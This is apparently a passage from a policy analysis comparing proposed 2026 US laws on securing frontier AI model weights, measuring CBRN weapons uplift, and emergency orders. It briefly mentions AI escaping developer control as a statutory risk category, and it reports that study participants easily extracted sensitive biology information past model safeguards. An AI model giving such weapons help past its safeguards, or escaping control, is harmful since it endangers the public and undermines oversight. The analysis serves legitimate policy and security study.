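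| **Large frontier developer** | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Write, publish and follow a risk plan that covers the security of weights, and hire an auditor every year |
| **Very large frontier developer** | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough |

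Under Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a model's usefulness to a weapon-maker does not affect which tier its developer is in. It also would not bring a specialised biology model under the bill, which covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A company could train an enormous model on nothing but viral genomes and have no duties under the bill. S. 5616 would have covered such a model if it was above the computing threshold.

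The revenue test creates another gap. A well-funded laboratory might spend several billion dollars on a model while selling nothing. With revenue below $50 million, it would not count as a large developer and would not need a plan for protecting its weights, even though foreign spies would presumably be as interested in it as in a company with customers.

Obernolte and Trahan had good reasons to use a financial threshold. It spares small companies the cost of auditors and eases S. 5616's problem with students who fine-tune very large open models. But they could have required either high revenue or high spending, rather than both.

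The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write most of the rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary choose the level that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking better training methods into account. Better methods are a reason to lower the computing threshold, which only Congress could do.

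### Help with weapons as a "catastrophic risk"

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving help "that is not publicly available" in making or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

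The definition addresses Dewey Murdick's 2023 objection that chatbots add little to what people can already find. It excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere. That wording leaves room for dispute over the tool the Romney group had worried about, one that gathers scattered facts and explains them to a beginner. A court could reasonably find that a clear set of instructions is not substantially similar to a large collection of technical papers, but a company's lawyers would argue that every fact was already public.

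For this purpose, a general-purpose AI model does not count as a public source, so a company could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same ones. This mostly avoids the rising baseline of S. 5616, although a company might still argue that help from a free chatbot is "publicly available" under the main part of the definition.

An amendment by Representative Bob Latta, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, uses a simpler test of whether AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or deployment of a CBRN or cyber weapon. It sets no minimum number of victims and applies from development through release. This wording is easier to apply to an untested model because nobody has to predict how many people an attack would kill.

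A large developer's plan must cover the risks that fall within the definition of catastrophic risk. It must state the company's thresholds for deciding whether a model has a dangerous capability, how the company tests for it, and how the results affect decisions to release the model or use it internally. A company that found its model could help make a nerve agent would have to do whatever its plan required.

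### Protecting weights and reporting theft

The same plan must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A large developer must carry out the plan as well as write it, so it has a duty to secure the weights. This duty applies to all of the company's frontier models, including unreleased ones. Because it covers only "nonpublic" weights, companies don't have to guard weights they have already published, as they would under S. 5616.

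The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for these plans, including the part on cybersecurity, and would have to review them every year. S. 5616 set no such deadline. Neither bill specifies what kind of attacker a company must be able to stop, and it is doubtful that plans written by developers would keep out a foreign intelligence service.

The FRONTIER Act does not require companies to increase protection as a model's weapons capability grows. A company's plan must cover cybersecurity and set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the company could protect all its models equally. The bill allows but does not require the Under Secretary to tie security to those thresholds in the minimum requirements. A good company might also do so in its own plan.

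The duty is also limited to weights. It would not require any defence against distillation, and it does not mention training methods or other know-how, whereas S. 5616 at least referred to "other sensitive information".

If somebody steals the weights, the developer would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary, starting when it has good reason to believe the theft took place. It would also have to report unauthorised access or tampering, even if the intruder copied nothing. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. S. 5616 had no such requirement.

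This duty applies to all frontier developers and models, regardless of the developer's revenue or the model's capabilities. A developer below the revenue threshold would therefore have to report the theft of its weights, but the bill would not require it to prevent the theft. The report need not describe the stolen model's weapons capability, though that would be among the most useful things for the government to know. The Under Secretary could require this information by regulation.

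The reporting rules create some security risks. A company may remove sensitive details from its published plan, but it must send the Under Secretary the complete version. Commerce would then hold the confidential security plans of every large American AI developer, which would be an attractive target for foreign spies. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports of thefts, including thefts that a company had not yet fully contained. The bill restricts incident reports to people who need to see them, but more offices would still hold information worth stealing.

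Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who had opted in could sue to collect them.

S. 4656, a 2026 Senate bill, also covers both subjects in a single list. One entry covers flaws that could let someone extract a model, and the next covers worrying model behaviour, such as greater capability related to chemical or biological weapons. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lists the two separately, although a flaw that exposes a model is most serious when the model has such weapons capability.

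### Auditors and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act separates two checks that the June draft combined. An auditor determines whether a large developer is following its own plan, and a verifier determines whether a very large developer's plan and practices are adequate.

The auditor would visit once a year and have access to all the records, systems and staff needed for the audit. The company could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict note-taking, which is sensible because the notes could help someone break into its network. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. The company would publish a summary and a redacted report. An audit of this kind would catch a company that failed to install the strict access controls it promised, but not one that promised weak controls and installed them.

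Verifiers would need a licence from the Under Secretary, who would have to find them independent of the AI industry. They would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not hide a bad report from the Under Secretary. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether it was good enough.

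The bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Much would depend on those rules, because the bill itself doesn't require a company to adopt a verifier's recommendations. Still, if a company ignored a warning about weak security and its weights were then stolen, the written record of that warning would be very damaging to the company.

Since companies would choose their own verifiers, they might look for lenient ones. Obernolte and Trahan tried to prevent this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, so it would have a strong reason to be frank. But the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.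 Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to meet a high standard of proof.

Under the verifier's standard, a company's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to release a product, but it works badly for preventing theft. Suppose two models could give a terrorist the same help with a virus, but one is also much better at medical research. That model could pass with weaker security because its benefits are greater, even though it would give a thief the same weapon and be a more attractive target.

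Verification would take a while to begin and would cover few companies. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, and companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The June draft had required verifiers for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, much lower than the current threshold of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years. A company between those thresholds would have an auditor, but no one would be responsible for judging whether its plan was adequate.

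### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. This is the only part of the bill under which evidence of weapons capability could lead directly to an order about a particular model's security.

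The Secretary could make an order depend on whether a company had "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, if a new model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus and the company's network was easy to break into, the Secretary might forbid anyone to run the model until the company had secured the network. The order could apply to the whole model or only to certain users or uses.

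But the Secretary's power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's storage of a model. A company could obey an order by switching the model off and leaving the file on the same badly protected server. The Secretary could make better security a condition of switching the model back on, but a company in no hurry to do that could leave the file where it was. Adding the word "storage" to the section on orders would solve this.

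The bill also defines "imminent" broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be a foreseeable risk of harm. On a literal reading, a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if no attack is likely for years. A court might require more, but the Secretary would start with considerable freedom to decide which risks are imminent.

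The procedural limits are much firmer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The company could get a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes.

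This would have been much better than the private letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. It resembles the transparent statutory process that Anthropic said it would accept. Trahan's office adds that no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still avoid the limits by citing another reason, such as the fear of foreign military use in Howard Lutnick's letter.

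### The FRONTIER Act in committee

The FRONTIER Act has had energetic supporters but little progress. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia wanted a committee to amend and vote on it in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Speaker's decision not to act before the recess left very little time before 3 January 2027, when the bill will lapse unless it has become law. The bill would also override similar state laws, which has made it harder to pass.

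### An outline with graded hazards

On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline for another bill, which Jacobs' office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline appears to be *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a document from the same month. That framework would set hazard levels for dangers including weapons of mass destruction and require safeguards for each level.

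Biology laboratories already base their precautions on the germs they handle, regardless of the laboratory's size or wealth. A laboratory that studies harmless bacteria needs little more than clean benches and hand-washing, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed rooms and protective suits. Congress could likewise base an AI model's protection on its dangerous abilities rather than its size.

This would be the most direct link between weapons capability and security in any of these proposals, provided the safeguards at each level include protecting the weights from theft. The drafters would also have to decide how to protect a model before anyone has tested it. They could, for example, assign an untested model to the highest level its developer could reasonably expect it to reach.

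The outline imposes no duties. Its sponsors released it about six weeks before that Congress ended, so they will almost certainly have to introduce any resulting bill in the next one.

### Which proposals link weapons capability to security most directly?

The table ranks the proposals by how directly they tie the security required for a model's weights to the model's usefulness to a weapon-maker. A ranking by overall strength would instead put the FRONTIER Act first, because it has a detailed text, deadlines and penalties.

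| Proposal | Effect of weapons capability | Duty to protect weights |
|---|---|---|
| **1. November 2026 outline** | Helps to set a hazard level, which determines the safeguards | Likely, if the safeguards for each level cover theft |
| **2. FRONTIER Act** | Part of what plans and verifiers must consider, and a possible reason for an emergency order | Yes, for large developers, but the same duty applies whatever the model can do |
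| **3. Great American AI Act draft** | Part of what plans and verifiers must consider | Weaker, with voluntary federal standards and no section on emergency orders |
| **4. American AI Security Act** | The NSA must test for it before release | None reported |
| **5. Hawley-Blumenthal bill** | Energy Department tests cover "weaponization" in general | None, and the department may demand a copy of the weights |

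The two testing bills come last even though they would produce the best evidence about weapons. A few added lines could change that. Gottheimer and Lawler, for example, could require any developer whose model failed the NSA's weapons tests to meet a security standard written by the same agency. The FRONTIER Act already has a security duty and thresholds for dangerous abilities, so Congress would only have to make the duty depend on the thresholds.

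## Is weapons capability a workable legal test for which models need security?

Weapons capability is a poor first test of which AI models need security, because a developer can measure it only once a model exists and researchers have not agreed on how to measure it. It is more useful as a second test, for deciding which already protected models need more security. Since 2025, researchers have learned a good deal about measuring uplift, but their results depend heavily on the tasks they give participants.

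### Three kinds of trigger

A law can cover models with a measured capability, such as helping a beginner make a CBRN weapon. It can also let an official decide which models are dangerous, or use an easily measured proxy for danger, such as computing power or spending.

| Trigger | Can a developer tell whether the law covers its model? | When can it tell? | How might it escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
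| **Measured capability** | Only if the law names a test and a score | After training, or late in it | By testing badly |
| **Official's determination** | Not until the official decides | Whenever the official acts | By lobbying, or by withholding what it knows |
| **Computing power or spending** | Nearly always | Before training | By training more efficiently |

Proxies are easily the best of the three for certainty and timing. Drafters can also close some of the loopholes. The FRONTIER Act adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to the original run's total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by training in stages. It also combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Neither rule helps against more efficient training. Spending is an even looser guide to weapons capability, since a company could spend $1 billion on models that only make videos.

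The threshold in the published text of the FRONTIER Act is written as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260. A court would surely read it as 10<sup>26</sup>.

An official can consider more than such numbers, as the NSA's director could have done under H.R. 3919, the playbook bill, and can act quickly, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. But Anthropic could not have checked the day before whether the order would apply to it.

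Officials may also come to rely on the companies they oversee. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a proposal from OpenAI for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She warns that an agency that can keep updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best, which in AI is usually a developer.

A capability test comes closest to what worries legislators. Whether it can work depends on whether anyone can measure the capability reliably.

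### What the trials have found

Early trials were small and found little effect. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with language models from the summer of 2023 and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. This seems to be the experiment that Jeff Alstott would not discuss at the 2023 Senate hearing. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones RAND tested.

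The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, practicing standard techniques that together resemble the steps of producing a virus.

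Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating these figures as a worst case.

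A study of work done entirely on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI group also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

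Both groups of researchers used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If a law covered models that give "substantial" help with biology, a regulator could cite the computer study to argue that the law applied to these models, and the developer could cite the laboratory trial to argue that it didn't. Congress would have to choose the task used to measure that help, or tell an agency to choose it.

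The choice of test users also matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A test that used only novices could therefore miss the people a model helps most. The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), the House export control bill, avoided this problem by referring to "experts or non-experts".

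### Why did the laboratory trial find so little?

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily learn from text. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. The December 2025 pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes knowledge from "real" uplift for this reason, and notes that few researchers had publicly tried to measure the latter.

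The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's notebooks and chat records with colleagues from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND. They looked at one task that began with planning on a computer. The original analysis counted four people in the AI group who made the wrong choice at that stage, but the new one found 27. Only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

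This makes the 2025 result much less reassuring about current models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, and several of its staff took part in the computer study, so these sources are not fully independent. The reanalysis is a prediction about what a new laboratory trial would find, and confirming it would require such a trial.

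The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a whole design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

### How developers apply their own thresholds

Several leading developers already use capability thresholds, though mainly to decide whether and how to release a model. These developers don't all measure the same thing. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues point out that studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which weapons they cover, what they compare the model with and how they score the results.

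Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to define the terms of their study carefully in advance. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants had to have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. The imagined attack had to aim for at least 100 casualties. One group wrote plans with the model, another used an ordinary search engine, and a third started with the search engine and then revised their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

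Gupta and colleagues found that the model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's in all four CBRN fields. But they confirmed material uplift, meaning a statistically significant and reasonably large improvement over public tools, only for radiological weapons. Amazon used the findings in its decisions about safeguards and release. The study measured the quality of written plans, so it can't show whether anyone could carry them out.

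The difference between those two findings matters to a drafter. H.R. 3919 gave as an example AI that matches human experts in CBRN matters. The model might have met that standard in every field, but it would have met a test of uplift in only one.

Anthropic has also used trials of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that its tests found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level in 2025. Under Anthropic's policy, that level includes tighter security for the model's weights, so the company had already tied weapons capability to security requirements, which Congress has not done. But Zhang and colleagues also say that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, often only eight to ten. A company may reasonably take precautions on such limited evidence, but a regulator who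 fined a company on the same basis would have trouble defending the fine in court.

### The lack of agreed methods

Khan argued in June 2026 that there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN capability. OpenAI's proposal would have had the Commerce Department's AI testing centre develop them later, with the companies it was to test. The government has experts on these weapons, but much of what they know is classified. Khan says agencies lack workable arrangements for clearances and data sharing to use this knowledge in testing models. She also cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law.

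She is right about the current state of the science, but a law can work without a consensus among scientists. An agency could choose a method, publish it for comment and revise it later. The Amazon study shows that testers can write down the main choices before testing starts.

It is harder to decide how a law should treat inconclusive tests, as most have been. If a law covered a model only when a trial found statistically significant uplift, a developer could avoid it by running a small trial and finding no significant uplift. Even a trial with 153 people would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success.

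Congress could avoid this by making the developer show that large uplift is unlikely. A rule might cover any model unless the top of the plausible range for its uplift is below a set limit. In the 2025 laboratory trial, the top of the range was 2.62 times the success rate without AI. The models would have been exempt under a limit of three times that rate, but covered under a limit of two. Small trials produce wide ranges, so the rule would give developers a reason to run large ones.

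### Capability is known only after training

A capability test can't be used to decide how to protect a model during training, and a good trial takes months more after training ends. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, two new models came out before it ended, and the results appeared in February 2026.

Developers can get some warning by testing earlier versions of a model. The ENFORCE Act also covered models that resembled known dangerous ones. That provision would help more with the second model of a dangerous kind than with the first, and it is vague enough to cause many disputes.

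Until a model has been tested for weapons capability, a proxy such as size is a better legal test. A law could require basic protection for every model above a certain size from the first day of training, then tighten or relax the requirement based on the results. Some developers would spend months guarding models that turned out to be harmless, but without the rule, developers could leave dangerous ones exposed for the same period.

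### Safeguards can hide what a model can do

A model that refuses to answer questions about weapons may still be capable of answering them. That capability matters for a security rule because a thief can remove the refusals, but a careless tester may mistake them for a lack of capability.

Testers can address most of this by switching off the safeguards they control, as the researchers did in the laboratory trial. A security rule should then disregard the safeguards, as the ENFORCE Act's definition did. The review in S. 5616, the Romney group's Senate bill, instead assessed the safeguards themselves.

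Safeguards may not have hidden much of what models could do in 2025. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

### Does theft matter if similar models are free?

Someone trying to build a weapon gains little from stealing a model if an equally helpful one is free to download. A developer could therefore argue that its model needs no special protection, even if it scores high on tests of weapons capability.

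One developer, Reflection, has tested its model in roughly this way. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam was more useful to a novice planning a biological weapon than Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trial covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work, and according to the report, its results were not statistically significant. Amazon instead compared its model with a search engine.

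Comparing a new model with those already public, as Reflection does, is risky for decisions about release. If each developer has to show only that its model is not much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in danger can add up without any developer breaking the rule. The comparison makes sense for theft, because what matters there is what a thief would gain beyond what public models already offer. A law could use a search engine as the baseline for release and the best public model as the baseline for extra security. The extra security requirements would then relax when public models caught up, though companies and governments would still have commercial and military reasons to guard the weights.

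### Secret tests and the courts

A tester can't publish all its questions about weapons, because the questions and model answers might help someone build one. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on questions they had seen. But a company that can't see the test has trouble showing that the result was wrong.

H.R. 3919 had no procedure for challenging the NSA director's decision, and had little need for one because the decision imposed no duties. A binding law would need a fairer process. Khan notes that agencies must usually give notice of a binding rule, take public comments and explain their reasons. An agency could do this for its testing method and scoring rules while keeping the test questions secret.

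The FRONTIER Act goes further for its emergency orders by requiring the Secretary of Commerce, at a hearing on a provisional order, to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. This requirement has no exception for classified information, so the Secretary might have to choose between disclosing it and losing the case.

The courts would have a limited role. A company could not go to court until the Secretary had replaced the provisional order with a final one, except to bring a constitutional claim. The judge could then overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under that standard, judges check whether the official had a reasoned basis for the decision and seldom redo the science. A company with good evidence that a test was flawed would therefore have its best chance at the hearing, before an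 officer whom the Secretary may have chosen.

### One model under five laws

Suppose an American company has just trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model matches human experts on biology tests. Only the company's staff have access to it, and they use it for research. Over the past three years, the company has earned $2 billion and spent $4 billion on AI development, which makes it a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act but not a "very large" one. The table assumes that each bill became law as introduced and that its deadlines have passed.

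| Text | Does it cover the model? | Must the company protect the weights? | Effect of the biology scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S. 5616** | Unclear. The model is large enough, but it must be "accessible to users in the United States", and staff may not count as users | Yes, if the law covers the model and CISA has issued its standards | None on the security duty |
| **H.R. 3919** | Only if the NSA director decides that its theft would be a grave threat | No | A strong reason for the director to cover it |
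| **Section 6601** | Probably, as "advanced" AI, a term the law doesn't define | No, the guidance is voluntary | None |
| **ENFORCE Act** | Unclear. High scores may not prove that the model makes weapons much easier to build | Not automatically, though Commerce could require a licence to export the weights | The main reason to cover it |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Almost certainly, because staff use it | Yes, under the company's own published plan | None on the basic duty, though they could contribute to an emergency order |

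Under the ENFORCE Act's temporary definition (described in that bill's entry), a dispute over this model would probably depend on the two 2026 studies. Commerce could cite novices who beat experts on computer tasks, and the company could cite novices who did no better in a laboratory. Commerce might still win by arguing that someone could foreseeably modify the model to be more dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves some doubt about whether it covers a model that nobody uses. The bill covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company might argue that a finished model stored on a server is neither. Other parts of the bill deal with development and storage, so a court would probably reject this argument, but the drafters could easily have ruled it out.

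The assumption about revenue matters more. If the company had revenue of only $40 million over the three years, the bill would not require it to protect the weights, because the bill does not cover well-funded laboratories that sell little.

Coverage can also depend on how much computation a company uses. If the company had used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and gotten the same biology scores, neither S. 5616 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the model, but the NSA director could still cover it under H.R. 3919.

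A combined trigger would handle both models better. The large model would get basic protection from the start of training, and stricter protection once it matched the experts. The smaller model would come under the law because of its scores. The law would therefore have to require some small developers to test their models, but it could not sensibly require this of all of them. Biden's executive order suggests a way to choose which ones, because it set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That would still miss a small general-purpose model that was unusually good at biology.

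## Would the proposed security duties stop a foreign state from stealing a model?

None of the proposed duties would likely stop a foreign intelligence service that made stealing a particular model a top priority. Nobody yet knows how to run a commercial AI service that could withstand such an attack, and fines would not change that. A well-written duty could still stop criminals, many dishonest employees and some of the more routine operations by foreign states.

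### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security provides the usual standard: five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should be able to stop. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways of stealing weights. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
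|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | No minimum |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | No minimum |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Two |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies | Four |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight |

The gap between SL4 and SL5 is large. SL4 is meant to stop the kind of operation that leading agencies can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the handful that a top state cares about most. A developer at SL4 would usually be safe from the more common operations but might still lose its weights to one of the top-priority ones.

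RAND researchers wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The experts they consulted mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. A regulator would therefore have the least expert agreement to rely on when writing a rule against foreign spies, where the stakes are highest.

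### Work on SL5 since 2024

The most detailed attempt to describe SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

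Under the draft, a developer would train and study its models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves within that network, with physical limits on how fast data could leave. Today's AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chipmakers need years to add them, so companies could not comply with a law that ordered them to reach SL5 next year. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, adds that even the most advanced hardware protections rely on dozens of components, and that compromising any one of them could expose the weights.

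The draft also covers only development, training and internal use. A chatbot's weights have to be on servers that customers can reach, and RAND's researchers thought developers would need new technology to offer such a service at SL5. S. 5616 clearly covered these public models, which are the hardest to isolate, but perhaps not internal models that a company could put on a closed network.

### What developers say about their own security

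In her talk *Security*, Thiergart said that developers do not publicly state which security level they have reached, and that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already rules out that practice.

Anthropic has been unusually open about the limits of its security. In its February 2026 risk report, it described controls such as slowing the transfer of data out of sensitive systems, requiring a second employee to approve access to weights, and allowing only approved software on staff devices. The company designed its security to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, but not state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

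That last exclusion is broader than it sounds, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. The definition doesn't mention skill, so the programme may not claim to stop an employee who is well placed to steal the weights. On RAND's scale, the programme seems to fall a little short of SL3, which includes protection against insiders.

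In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that no frontier developer could yet withstand the strongest state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' networks, but RAND and the SL5 Task Force give little reason to doubt the claim. The company also expects the problem to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers more carefully and block more dangerous requests. Rules that improve a model's public safeguards could therefore increase the need for a security duty.

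Anthropic has tied security to weapons capability since its first policy in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version, makes two recommendations for the whole industry:

- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon, its developer should take precautions against opportunistic theft.
- If a model could replace the rare experts needed to create new ones, its developer should probably have security roughly in line with SL4.

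It is sensible to recommend less security for models that would most help small groups without much expertise. Such groups are unlikely to include elite hackers, and SL3 should stop even a well-funded terrorist organisation from stealing a model itself. Models that would most help well-resourced weapons programmes need more protection because those programmes may have a state's hackers behind them. The lower recommendation does leave a gap, since a state could steal one of the less protected models and pass it on.

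For its own models, however, Anthropic promises only to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, even for the second kind. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it is also a good argument for a law, because a duty on every American developer would remove much of the disadvantage of improving safeguards before competitors do.

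### Known break-ins

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from a staff forum, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker apparently did not get any training data or algorithms. CryptoSlate, citing a *New York Times* story, reported that OpenAI told its staff but not the FBI because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

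A company is poorly placed to make that judgment, which is one reason to require companies to report. But the FRONTIER Act would probably not have required a report in this case, because the hacker took design secrets, not model weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, later said the company's security could not protect its key secrets from foreign actors who got inside, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI replied that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

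In 2026 an attack through widely used software packages compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and gave the attackers some of the company's source code. Investigators found no evidence of damage to core intellectual property, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*. In July the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts. Harjas (2026) concludes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a state could easily steal the leading companies' secrets.

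That seems plausible for design secrets and code but less clear for weights, because copying several terabytes from a monitored system is harder than getting into an employee's account. None of these cases shows a foreign state stealing a leading model's weights, but that is weak reassurance, since national security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states.

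Suppliers are another weak point. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a digital key to several of its models, ai.rud.is reports. One was Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody got the weights. A duty that covered only a developer's own network would miss such cases.

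### What standard would each approach produce?

The levels in this table are estimates, based on how closely each proposal resembles RAND's benchmarks.

| Approach | Probable level | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| **CISA standards (S. 5616)** | SL3, with parts of SL4 | Yes |
| **NSA guidance (section 6601)** | Whatever each company chooses | No |
| **Developer's plan and outside audit (FRONTIER Act)** | SL2 or SL3 | Yes, if the developer is large |
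| **Government-run site (H.R. 3919)** | SL5 at best | The bill called only for a study |

CISA would probably have started with existing federal standards. RAND includes NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive government information, in SL3, and FedRAMP High, the government's strictest general standard for cloud services, in SL4. But each level has many other requirements, so a company could meet either standard without reaching the corresponding level. RAND also cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate the country's critical infrastructure, despite existing security requirements.

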